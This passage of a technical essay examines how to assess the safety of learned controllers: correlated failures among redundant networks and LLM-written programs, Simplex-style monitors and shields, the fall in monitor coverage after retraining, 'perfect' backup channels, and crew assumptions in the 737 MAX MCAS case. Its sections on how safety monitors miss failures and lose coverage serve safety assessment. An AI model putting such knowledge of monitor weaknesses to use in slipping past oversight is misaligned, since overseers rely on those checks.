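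Coverage is useful to a designer because no voting rule can recover an object that every detector gets wrong, but a safety assessment needs a more specific measure. Within an image, the average gives a missed distant parked car the same weight as a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path. It also treats each image separately, so it does not show whether both detectors keep missing the same pedestrian until the vehicle reaches them.

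### Programs written by language models

Language models have revived interest in N-version programming because they make extra versions easy to produce. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, a filter similar to Knight and Leveson's acceptance test. They then compared which of the remaining tests each program failed.

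On ordinary inputs, 66% of the pairs that Nogueira and colleagues compared failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, 72% did. They acknowledge that their calculation of chance assumes that all tests of a given type are equally difficult. This does not weaken the result for a safety assessment, because uneven difficulty is what makes versions fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

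They also measured how much a majority vote helped. An average program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. A vote of three raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%. The following figures show what share of the improvement expected under independence the votes achieved:

| Source of the versions | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
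| From the least correlated pair of models | 59% | 69% |

The choice of model had the greatest effect on how independent the programs' failures were. Using different programming languages helped somewhat, but varying the instructions made little difference, even when they asked for unconventional solutions. Stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but each model still tended to repeat its own mistakes. Groups that mixed programs from the most reliable pair of models solved 97% of problems, slightly fewer than the 98% that the better of the two solved by itself.

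Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. A test suite that happened to separate the 16 patterns would make these programs look more diverse than they are.

None of the twelve models was among the most capable of 2026, and newer models may make fewer and different mistakes. The problems were also short and precisely specified, so the models had no ambiguities to misread in the same way, which should if anything have made their failures more independent. The results also matter for conventional software. If two teams use the same model to write flight programs, keeping the teams separate no longer does much to ensure that the programs fail independently.

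### Why opacity matters

Engineers usually argue that failures are independent by considering known causes of shared failure, such as a power supply or pipe that two pumps might share. They have no list of causes for a network's errors, although they can check for some links between two networks' training, such as shared images, starting weights or methods of varying the images. Labels are a particularly difficult link because testing can miss the errors they cause. Suppose the instructions for both data sets told labellers to skip signs that are mostly in shadow. Both networks would learn to ignore such signs, and if the test images were labelled under the same instructions, the misses would count as correct answers.

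The strength of a known link is also often uncertain. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several pre-trained networks on four unrelated image datasets. Networks built on one pre-trained family had lower error rates than those built on another on all four datasets. This suggests that a pre-trained network's quality carries over to every network built on it. But the comparison used average error rates, so it does not show that two networks with the same origin fail on the same inputs.

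Shared mistakes are hard to predict in handwritten software too, but they are easier to check for once found. Nobody predicted which mistakes the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment would share. Once the failures appeared, the researchers could read the code, find the missing 180-degree case and check every other program for it. After two networks miss the same sign, engineers can collect more pictures of such signs and retrain, but they can only find out whether a third network has the same weakness by testing it.

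Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, argue that since assessors cannot assume independence, they have to estimate how dependent the versions are, which is difficult. The difficulty is mainly one of numbers. Suppose networks A and B each miss one sign in a thousand and engineers test both on 15,000 approaches. Network A will miss about 15 signs. Even if B detects all 15, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that B misses at most 18% of the signs that A misses. Stronger claims need many more failures:

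| Claim about the signs that A misses | Misses by A needed, all detected by B | Approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| B misses at most 18% | 15 | 15,000 |
| B misses at most 1% | 300 | 300,000 |
| B misses at most 0.1%, as if independent | 3,000 | 3 million |

By the rule of three, showing directly that the pair fails together at most once in a million approaches also takes three million approaches. Gottschalk and colleagues show more generally that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. The saving they calculated for two networks is therefore available only to engineers who already have good reason to believe the networks fail independently. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about ordinary programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments cannot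 justify assuming independence at very low failure rates and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

Some ways of searching for shared errors take less work. Engineers can run two networks, A and B, on unlabelled recordings and have people examine only the images on which the networks disagree. This finds many individual errors but misses the images on which both networks are wrong in the same way. A better approach is to collect as many of A's failures as possible, including failures in service, and test B on them. The result is accurate only to the extent that the collection contains the various kinds of failure in realistic proportions.

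A second network can still be useful. Engineers cannot multiply the two networks' measured failure rates and enter the product in a fault tree, but they can test the pair as a single system and claim whatever joint failure rate the data support. This is feasible for an objective like the taxi warning's 2 × 10⁻⁴.

### Which kinds of diversity help

The case for independent failures is strongest when the models use different sensors. Low sun may hide a sign from a camera without affecting lidar, which supplies its own light, and fog that weakens lidar has much less effect on radar. Engineers can assess each cause separately, as they would for two pumps, and the experiment with digits seen from different angles provides some support. But this argument covers only the causes engineers have listed. A lorry parked in front of the sign hides it from both the camera and the lidar, and the people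 who labelled the data for both may have made the same omissions.

In the pedestrian example of Werling and colleagues, even a small overlap between the sensors' misses would dominate the calculated failure probability. The sensors work on different physical principles, which is a good reason to expect little overlap but hardly enough to show that there is almost none.

Separate training data helps mainly if it adds information. Dividing one collection between two networks leaves each with less to learn from, and the pair gained nothing in Gottschalk and colleagues' tests. A second collection from other airports, in other seasons, with its own labelling instructions, is more promising because it removes some of the gaps the networks would otherwise share. Giving the networks different layouts and starting weights is easy, but an applicant should claim almost no credit for it.

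Giving a second channel a different task may reduce shared failures more than training another network to look for No Entry signs. For example, the channel could compare the aircraft's position with a map of prohibited areas. A shadow on a sign makes the sign harder to detect but does not affect the map comparison, so the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula should be small. The map channel has its own weaknesses, such as an out-of-date map, but engineers understand them better, and the channel need not be learned. The evidence for changing only the training objective, as with the penalty for shared errors, is much weaker.

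### One error across a fleet

The vehicles in a fleet usually all carry the same trained model. If the model is static, every copy produces the same error when given the same input. For example, if an airport repaints its signs in a way the network cannot read, every aircraft of that type will miss them until someone notices the problem.

The average failure probability per flight hour does not show whether failures are spread out or clustered. Suppose a fleet makes 5,000 taxi operations a day and the sign detector fails in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of them. If the failures are spread evenly, the fleet misses one sign a day, or 365 a year. If they all came from a rare condition that occurred on only one day a year, the annual total would be the same, but about 7% of that day's operations would miss a sign. A safety objective that limits only the average does not distinguish between these cases, although air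 traffic control could probably cope much better with one missed sign a day than with 365 in one day.

Identical copies are also poor backups for each other. If two aircraft approach the same junction in the same light, and each depends on the same network to stop at the sign, neither can rely on the other to stop. With a learned controller, every vehicle shares the function most exposed to unfamiliar conditions.

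Buying from different suppliers reduces this risk only as far as the suppliers' models differ. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of several hospitals that each use similar public data to develop a model that sets medicine doses, where the models could recommend wrong doses in many hospitals at once. They see the same danger for makers of self-driving cars who train on similar data. A regulator who approves each product separately would have no reason to compare the products' errors.

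## Can a monitor or backup controller make up for a learned one?

A second channel can be a small conventional program that only detects danger and brings the machine to safety, which is far easier than driving or flying well. If engineers could prove that this program always steps in correctly and in time, the learned controller's failure probability would matter much less.

### How the Simplex arrangement works

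The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed for control systems. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe it as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge, by repeating a short cycle many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
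2. The monitor calculates where that command would take the machine.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the backup takes over.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while recovery is still possible. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to start braking before the gap to a stopped vehicle shrinks to that length, and early enough to allow for its own delay.

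The safety proof uses a set of safe states. From each of these states, the backup must have at least one command that keeps the machine inside the set. If the machine starts inside the set and the monitor blocks every command that would take it out, the machine never leaves the set. The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works, so developers can retrain the controller without redoing the proof.

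For this to work, the sensors must report the machine's position and surroundings correctly, and the backup must cope with every state in which it may take over. Engineers must also be able to describe the safe region. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds that the region must leave the machine enough freedom to do its job and be easier to assure than the learned component. A backup that has to land an aeroplane or climb away is a much larger program to verify than one that only stops a car in its lane.

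The proof also depends on physical figures that can change. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, studied a variant called a shield, which alters an unsafe command as little as possible instead of handing over control. Their simulated vehicle steered between ten obstacles, and the shield calculated its braking distance from its mass, speed and braking force. When the mass or braking force changed and the shield still used the old figures, collisions occurred. Updating the figures eliminated the collisions. In the example above, a car whose worn brakes slow it at only 4 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop. If the monitor still waited until the obstacle was 18.75 metres away, the car would hit it at about 31 kilometres per hour.

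### Retraining can make a monitor less effective

Few monitors have been proven to handle every danger. Engineers more often measure a monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident. If a controller creates one dangerous situation per 1,000 hours and the monitor has a coverage of 99%, they can expect one accident per 100,000 hours. The 99% may no longer hold after developers retrain the controller, even if the monitor is unchanged, because the new controller may create different dangerous situations.

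In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this is safe. They used reinforcement learning to train a single network to drive a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their monitor was a conventional program that tracked objects ahead with lidar, a sensor the network did not use, and triggered emergency braking if the car got too close to one. They saved the controller at five points in its training and sent each version on the same 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

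Each trip ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same commands with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This showed, crash by crash, whether the monitor would have prevented it. Between the second and fifth versions, the controller improved at every traffic level, and the vehicle as a whole got worse:

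| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage of the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice the pedestrians and vehicles | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With the monitor on, the fifth version crashed an average of 0.174 times per kilometre across the four levels. Reusing the coverage measured on the second version would have given a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

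Training mainly removes the errors that the monitor would have caught, so the monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations it resolves, can fall even as accidents become less frequent. Suppose a controller causes 100 dangerous situations, of which 80 are easy for the monitor and 20 are hard. If the monitor resolves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, its coverage is 74% and 26 accidents remain. If further training then removes 60 of the easy situations, the monitor resolves 20 of the remaining 40. Its coverage drops to 50%, while the number of accidents falls to 20.

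In this example the vehicle is still safer than before. However far removing easy errors lowers coverage, it cannot by itself add accidents. The vehicle becomes less safe only if training also makes some of the hard situations more common. If the 20 hard situations became 30, the controller would still cause half as many dangerous situations as at the start, but 29 of them would end in an accident.

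The experiment followed only one training run of a very poor driver, whose best version still crashed about every three and a half kilometres. The increase in default traffic is tiny, and with the monitor on, the fifth version crashed less often than the first at every level. The monitor also could not cause accidents in this set-up, whereas real emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. Because it can occur, a safety argument cannot simply assume that coverage stays unchanged.

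Engineers have to measure coverage, the share of dangerous situations that the monitor or backup resolves, again after each retraining, and this gets harder as the controller improves. By the rule of three, showing at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence takes about 300 dangerous situations, all resolved. A controller that creates one such situation per 10,000 hours would need 3 million hours to produce them. Simulation can produce them faster, but only if the simulated controller makes the same mistakes as the real one.

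A later experiment with a simulated robot arm found the same fall in coverage but no loss of overall safety. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated an arm that puts a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a single picture whether each attempt had worked. The arm learned only from attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the model's judgments did not affect its training.

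Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The failures of interest were "hovers", in which the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor. The judge wrongly passed 31.1% of hovers before training and 50.0% afterwards, because a larger share were then below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, it passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Undetected hovers still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of attempts, because hovers had become much rarer.

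Refitting the arm's settings to all attempts, good and bad, was alone enough to raise the judge's miss rate to 41.4%, so roughly half of the increase did not come from learning from success. The experiment also covers only a simple controller with one judge and one camera angle, but it does show that the effect is not limited to driving or lidar.

### A channel that may be perfect

Coverage would not need remeasuring if a backup never failed. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) work out how much credit an assessor can give to a backup that probably, but not certainly, never fails.

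Littlewood and Rushby started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to call it faultless, so its failure probability only had to be shown to be at most 10⁻³ per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and it might contain no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call a protection system, or channel, perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. An assessor cannot be sure that a channel is perfect, but can state a probability that it is imperfect.

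Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails on a demand only if both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B,

where p_A is A's failure probability per demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible channels is wrong, because a demand that causes one to fail is often hard for the other as well. Here the second factor is the probability that B is imperfect. B's design determines whether it is imperfect, and that is the same on every demand, so a failure of A on a difficult demand does not make imperfection in B more likely. The bound already includes the extra failures that difficult demands might cause in B, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

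With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding another 10⁻⁵ for doubts that affect both channels, such as whether the safety requirements are correct. This brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. If both factors were 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of this allowance.

The allowance is needed because an assessor's beliefs about the channels may be linked even if the channels are not. An assessor who sees A fail a test may wonder whether the people who specified B understood the problem. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) shows how much weaker the assessor's claim becomes if nothing is assumed about this link. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻²,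 can then support an expected failure probability of only about 0.05, almost all of which comes from the 5% doubts. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the method to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but hardly ever does, though linked beliefs are still a difficulty.

For a learned controller, the argument solves the problem that Terrosi and colleagues raised. A perfect monitor catches every dangerous situation, so retraining cannot shift the controller's errors towards those it misses. If the monitor is imperfect, the argument already assumes that it gives no protection, so retraining cannot make the bound too optimistic about it. Engineers therefore need to measure only the controller again after retraining. But this works only for a monitor that has never missed a dangerous situation. The lidar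 monitor in the driving experiment is known to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is the controller's own failure probability.

The same bound holds for failures per hour when a monitor watches a controller that runs continuously. A learned controller with a demonstrated rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would reach 10⁻⁹ if its monitor had a 10⁻⁴ probability of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, so 10⁻⁹ is the best case, before any allowance for parts the controller and monitor share.

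The resulting 10⁻⁹ also averages two very different cases. Every aircraft of a type carries the same monitor, so either all the monitors are perfect or none is. Over 100 million flight hours, the expected number of accidents is 0.1, which is the average of a 99.99% chance of none and a 0.01% chance of as many as 1,000, though the regulator would presumably ground the fleet long before that. The 10⁻⁹ depends on the judgement that this one design has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being imperfect, and no record of similar designs is large enough to check that judgement.

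### What the argument demands of the backup

The claim of perfection is plausible only for a very simple channel. The evidence would include a formal specification of the critical properties, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests with no failures. A single failure in those tests disproves the claim, and the developers then have to replace the channel. A neural network that misses one sign in a thousand could serve as channel A but not as channel B, because it is known to fail.

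A monitor can be programmed perfectly and still cause harm if the rule it enforces doesn't fit the situation. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aeroplane really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that how well a rule matches the danger it stands for is a matter of reliability, because the match varies between situations, and that a claim of perfection cannot cover it.

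Flight 903 also shows that a false alarm can be dangerous. A reactor that shuts down needlessly is safe, if expensive, but an aircraft may need the function that the monitor has switched off. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that if false alarms have serious consequences, the monitor's probability of imperfection with respect to them may need to be as low as 10⁻⁶. A much weaker claim is enough if the alarm only prompts the pilots to run a checklist.

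### Using learned outputs in the safety layer

Simple monitors intervene too often because they use little information. Bansal and colleagues built on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program looks for obstacles in lidar data. Geometry guarantees that the program will detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. This guarantee gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop. But the program cannot determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it also stops the car for vehicles parked harmlessly to one side.

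Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to rely on unverified learned outputs. Synergistic Simplex breaks this rule in one respect, by giving the safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned system has detected. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. The safety layer can also send the learned planner the position of an obstacle it has missed, giving it a chance to steer around the obstacle before the brakes come on.

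The guarantee is that a missed obstacle cannot cause a collision, provided that the lanes are correct and the safety layer uses only learned functions that are independent of the learned obstacle detector whose errors it guards against. The designers define independence using a graph of the software, in which an arrow from one function to another means that faults can pass along it. A function is independent of the detector if no path of arrows connects them in either direction. The safety layer can therefore use lane detection, but not a step that prepares images for the detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer.

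In simulation, each system made ten runs towards an obstacle that the learned driver had been made to fail to detect. With the obstacle in its lane, the learned driver on its own crashed every time, while Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex never crashed. With the obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished the route in 10% of runs and Synergistic Simplex in 70%. In another simulator, sending obstacle positions to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping. All obstacles were stationary, the sensors worked perfectly, and the main tests used clear weather and no traffic.

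The independence condition still allows lane and obstacle detection to fail together. Both read the same sensors, and in the main tests one end-to-end driving model produces both outputs. Glare could spoil both at once without any arrow between them. The formulas of Bansal and colleagues cover this case. If every fault has a 50% chance of passing along each arrow, then when both functions are wrong, the vehicle fails with probability 0.75 without a safety layer, 0.5 with Perception Simplex and 0.625 with the new design.

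They reply that wrong lane boundaries are dangerous anyway and that neither design claims to handle them. That is true when a car drifts out of its lane. But if the software places a stopped vehicle in the wrong lane, the old design would brake and the new one might only ease off the throttle. An assessor should therefore ask how often lane and obstacle detection fail together, just as with two separately trained networks.

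### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another type of monitor, called an out-of-distribution detector, checks whether the learned component's inputs resemble its training data. SafeML, which flagged doubtful speed-limit signs in the platoon simulation, is an example. These monitors are attractive because networks often give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions change.

However, SafeML's misses and false alarms showed that an unfamiliar input is not the same as a dangerous one. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that a good detector of unfamiliar inputs is not necessarily a good safety monitor. They propose training a monitor to predict how well the component will perform.

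Researchers added haze and blur at many strengths to photographs of German traffic signs and measured how accurately a sign classifier read each degraded set. They trained a second network to recognise the level of risk from the image alone. The car drives normally where the classifier's accuracy is above 70%, slows down where it is between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person where it is below 40%.

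This ties the alarm to performance, which is an improvement, but it covers only the kinds of degradation that the developers thought to simulate. The monitor would probably rate a sharp image of a sign half in shadow as normal, because the image contains neither haze nor blur. The monitor is also a network, so it can make errors too, and these may well coincide with the classifier's because both receive the same image.

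False alarms are also a problem with such detectors, because the errors they look for are rare. Suppose a network errs on one input in a thousand, and a detector flags 90% of its errors and 5% of its correct answers. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would point to a real error. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much safety a monitor adds, how much hazard remains and how much the monitor reduces availability. All three depend on the monitored component, so they too have to be measured again after retraining.

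### Shared sensors

A shared sensor limits what a monitor can achieve, just as it limits any redundant channel. Littlewood and Rushby's formula for monitored systems has a separate term for failures of shared parts, which even a perfect monitor cannot reduce.

The software that cleans up sensor data can be shared in the same way. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because a poor algorithm failed to reject spikes in the data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. The algorithm had no separately designed backup, even though the Airbus flight controls use separately designed channels.

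Designers can also make a monitor's warnings depend on the controller it checks when they try to avoid false alarms. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfers gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels independently, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

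Separate sensors remove some of these links. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén propose a learned landing aid that picks out runway lights and markings. It has its own sensors, different from those that produce the pilot's enhanced picture, and a comparator checks the two against each other. But coverage can still fall with separate sensors, as it did in the driving experiment, where the monitor had its own lidar throughout.

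### The Space Shuttle's backup program

NASA faced the problem of shared software errors long before neural networks were considered for flight control. During launch and re-entry, four of the Space Shuttle's five main computers ran identical copies of the primary flight program and compared their results. This protected the crew if a computer broke, but a programming error would have affected all four copies, so the fifth computer ran a separate backup program written by a different contractor. The backup was simpler and could do little more than fly the Shuttle to orbit or return it to Earth.

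The backup also caused trouble. In April 1981, NASA postponed the Shuttle's first launch by two days because a small timing error at start-up kept the backup from synchronising with the primary computers. Each program worked on its own, and the fault was in the connection between them.

No crew ever had to engage the backup in flight. The flight record therefore shows that the primary software was very good, but not how well the backup would have worked after a real failure. Unlike Simplex, the backup also had no automatic rule for switching control. The commander or pilot had to recognise that all four primary computers were wrong and press a button on the hand controller, during the phases of flight that left the least time to decide.

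## What may an assessment assume about pilots?

Like the Space Shuttle, airliners depend on their crews after many kinds of failure. The engineers who certify an aeroplane must decide in advance what they may assume its pilots will do, and that assumption affects how reliable the equipment has to be.

### How crew action changes a safety objective

Suppose a fault makes an autopilot roll an aeroplane steadily to one side. If nobody reacts, the aeroplane crashes, so the failure condition is catastrophic and its rate must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the pilots will disconnect the autopilot within a few seconds, the fault only adds some work and reduces the safety margin. Engineers may then classify it as major, which allows a rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, a lower development assurance level, and a design in which one broken part can cause the fault.

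The FAA permits this reasoning within limits. It accepts the crew's ability to recognise a failure and temper its effects as a factor that can reduce severity, just as bad weather can increase it. But crew action must not take the place of sound system design, and engineers should also consider what happens if the pilots act late or not at all. Where an applicant relies on crew action, it has to verify three things:

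- The system really provides the warning, and the sensors and logic behind it always detect the situation, whatever its cause and whatever the phase of flight.
- The crew will recognise the warning.
- The crew can reasonably be expected to complete the action successfully and in time.

Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists review these points together, and in complex situations they may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight. The crew's action must not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other safety tasks, and the flight manual must describe it. If the crew must act immediately, the warning must get their attention while they can still prevent the accident. The FAA also treats the loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, normally a major one.

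A crew action either passes or fails the review. The FAA says numerical estimates of crew error are "not currently considered feasible", and analysts may treat an action that passes as satisfactorily accomplished. In effect, this sets the crew's failure probability in the fault tree to zero.

There is a case for this. Nobody has good figures for how often crews mishandle a new kind of failure, and an applicant could use an optimistic one to excuse a poor procedure. With a yes-or-no review, the applicant has to change the task or the system if the action is unreasonable. But leaving the number out of the tree has the same effect as entering zero, and the consequences grow with the credit that engineers take. Suppose the equipment fails exactly as often as its new rating allows. The following table shows the largest share of those failures that crews could mishandle without exceeding the original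 objective:

| Severity if the crew does nothing | Severity after credit for crew action | Mishandled failures the original objective would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Major | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophic | Hazardous | 1 in 100 |
| Catastrophic | Major | 1 in 10,000 |
| Catastrophic | Minor | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In the autopilot example, crews would have to respond correctly at least 9,999 times in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a mistake, which is more than a programme of ordinary size could run.

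### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, in October 2018 and March 2019, are the best-documented test of assumptions about pilots. In both, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS was a conventional control law, not a learned one.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. To counter this, MCAS lowered the nose when the measured angle passed a threshold by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. It reversed the movement once the angle fell. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying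 by hand with the flaps retracted. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the angle still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, contrasts this with the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, whose version of MCAS relies on two sensors. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the MAX was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. At a June 2016 meeting, Boeing staff discussed a false high reading and concluded that other systems would also react to it, that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison, and that no redesign was necessary.

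The severity rating made it acceptable for MCAS to depend on one sensor. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. It reasoned that pilots would notice the movement, could return to level flight with the control column or the trim, and would recognise continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they already had a procedure. If Boeing had rated the condition as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited dependence on one sensor.

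Boeing gave unintended operation a stricter rating, hazardous, for manoeuvres outside the normal range of flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how the calculation met the limit of 10⁻⁷. The reviewers found that the safety analysis multiplied the probability of a system failure by 10⁻³, the probability that the aeroplane would be flying in that outer range. The system failure itself could therefore have a probability of up to about 10⁻⁴. The reviewers considered that the 10⁻³ came from guidance for choosing flight tests and did not belong in a safety calculation. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that the events are independent, but a fault that forces the nose down can itself take an aeroplane out of normal flight.

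After the first crash, Boeing officials met the pilots' union at American Airlines. One official denied that a single fault could make MCAS fail, because the function and the trained pilot were both "part of the system". On this view, the pilot was the second channel. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the union's representatives objected that the crew of the crashed aeroplane had not even known it was on board.

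### Where the four seconds came from

MCAS could do more harm the longer it ran, because it moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and by then the stabiliser would have moved just over one degree, a change they could easily overcome. A ten-second movement at that rate, like the first one on the flight that crashed in 2018, comes to 2.7 degrees.

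The four seconds consist of one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. They come from FAA guidance for test flights, in which a test pilot waits before correcting a fault to imitate a less prepared crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this instruction into a design assumption about airline pilots, and it found no studies that supported the figures. The three seconds date from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Automation has since become so reliable that pilots may no longer watch it as closely. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second, so they did not have to show that one second was long enough.

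The evidence the reviewers found suggests that pilots take longer to respond than the FAA's figures allow. In several FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found times well above the FAA's figures, even for events the pilots expected. The studies of private pilots are weak evidence about airline crews, but the NASA study is directly relevant.

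In a 2012 simulator session, two Boeing test pilots dealt with a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One, with help from the other crew member, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, because the crew could no longer stop the aeroplane from gaining too much speed. An engineer then asked colleagues whether to raise the failure's rating to catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would respond too slowly.

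The rating did not change. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The chief engineer of the MAX programme told the committee that he learned of the result only in 2020, while preparing for his interview.

Results from two test pilots cannot establish how often airline crews would respond too slowly, but they do show that the outcome changed from manageable to catastrophic at a response time somewhere between four and ten seconds. The longer times in the NASA study make that range hard to dismiss. With such a sharp threshold, an assessment needs the full distribution of response times, because a typical value does not show how many crews would respond too late.

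### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its assumptions about MCAS in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS could produce, and observing how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn beside them, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to examine the response to unintended MCAS operation, regardless of the cause.

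The cause of the stabiliser's movement mattered because a false angle-of-attack reading has other effects. It triggers the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. It also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit and sets off alerts that the two pilots' instruments disagree. The simulator tests included none of these effects, because the engineers had reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. They had tested whether pilots could recognise a runaway stabiliser when nothing else was wrong.

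Boeing also assumed that repeated MCAS activations would be no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations that the pilot did not correct, the control column became too heavy to move. A Boeing engineer had written in June 2016 that a pilot could fight MCAS and gradually end up far out of trim, but did not consider it a safety problem.

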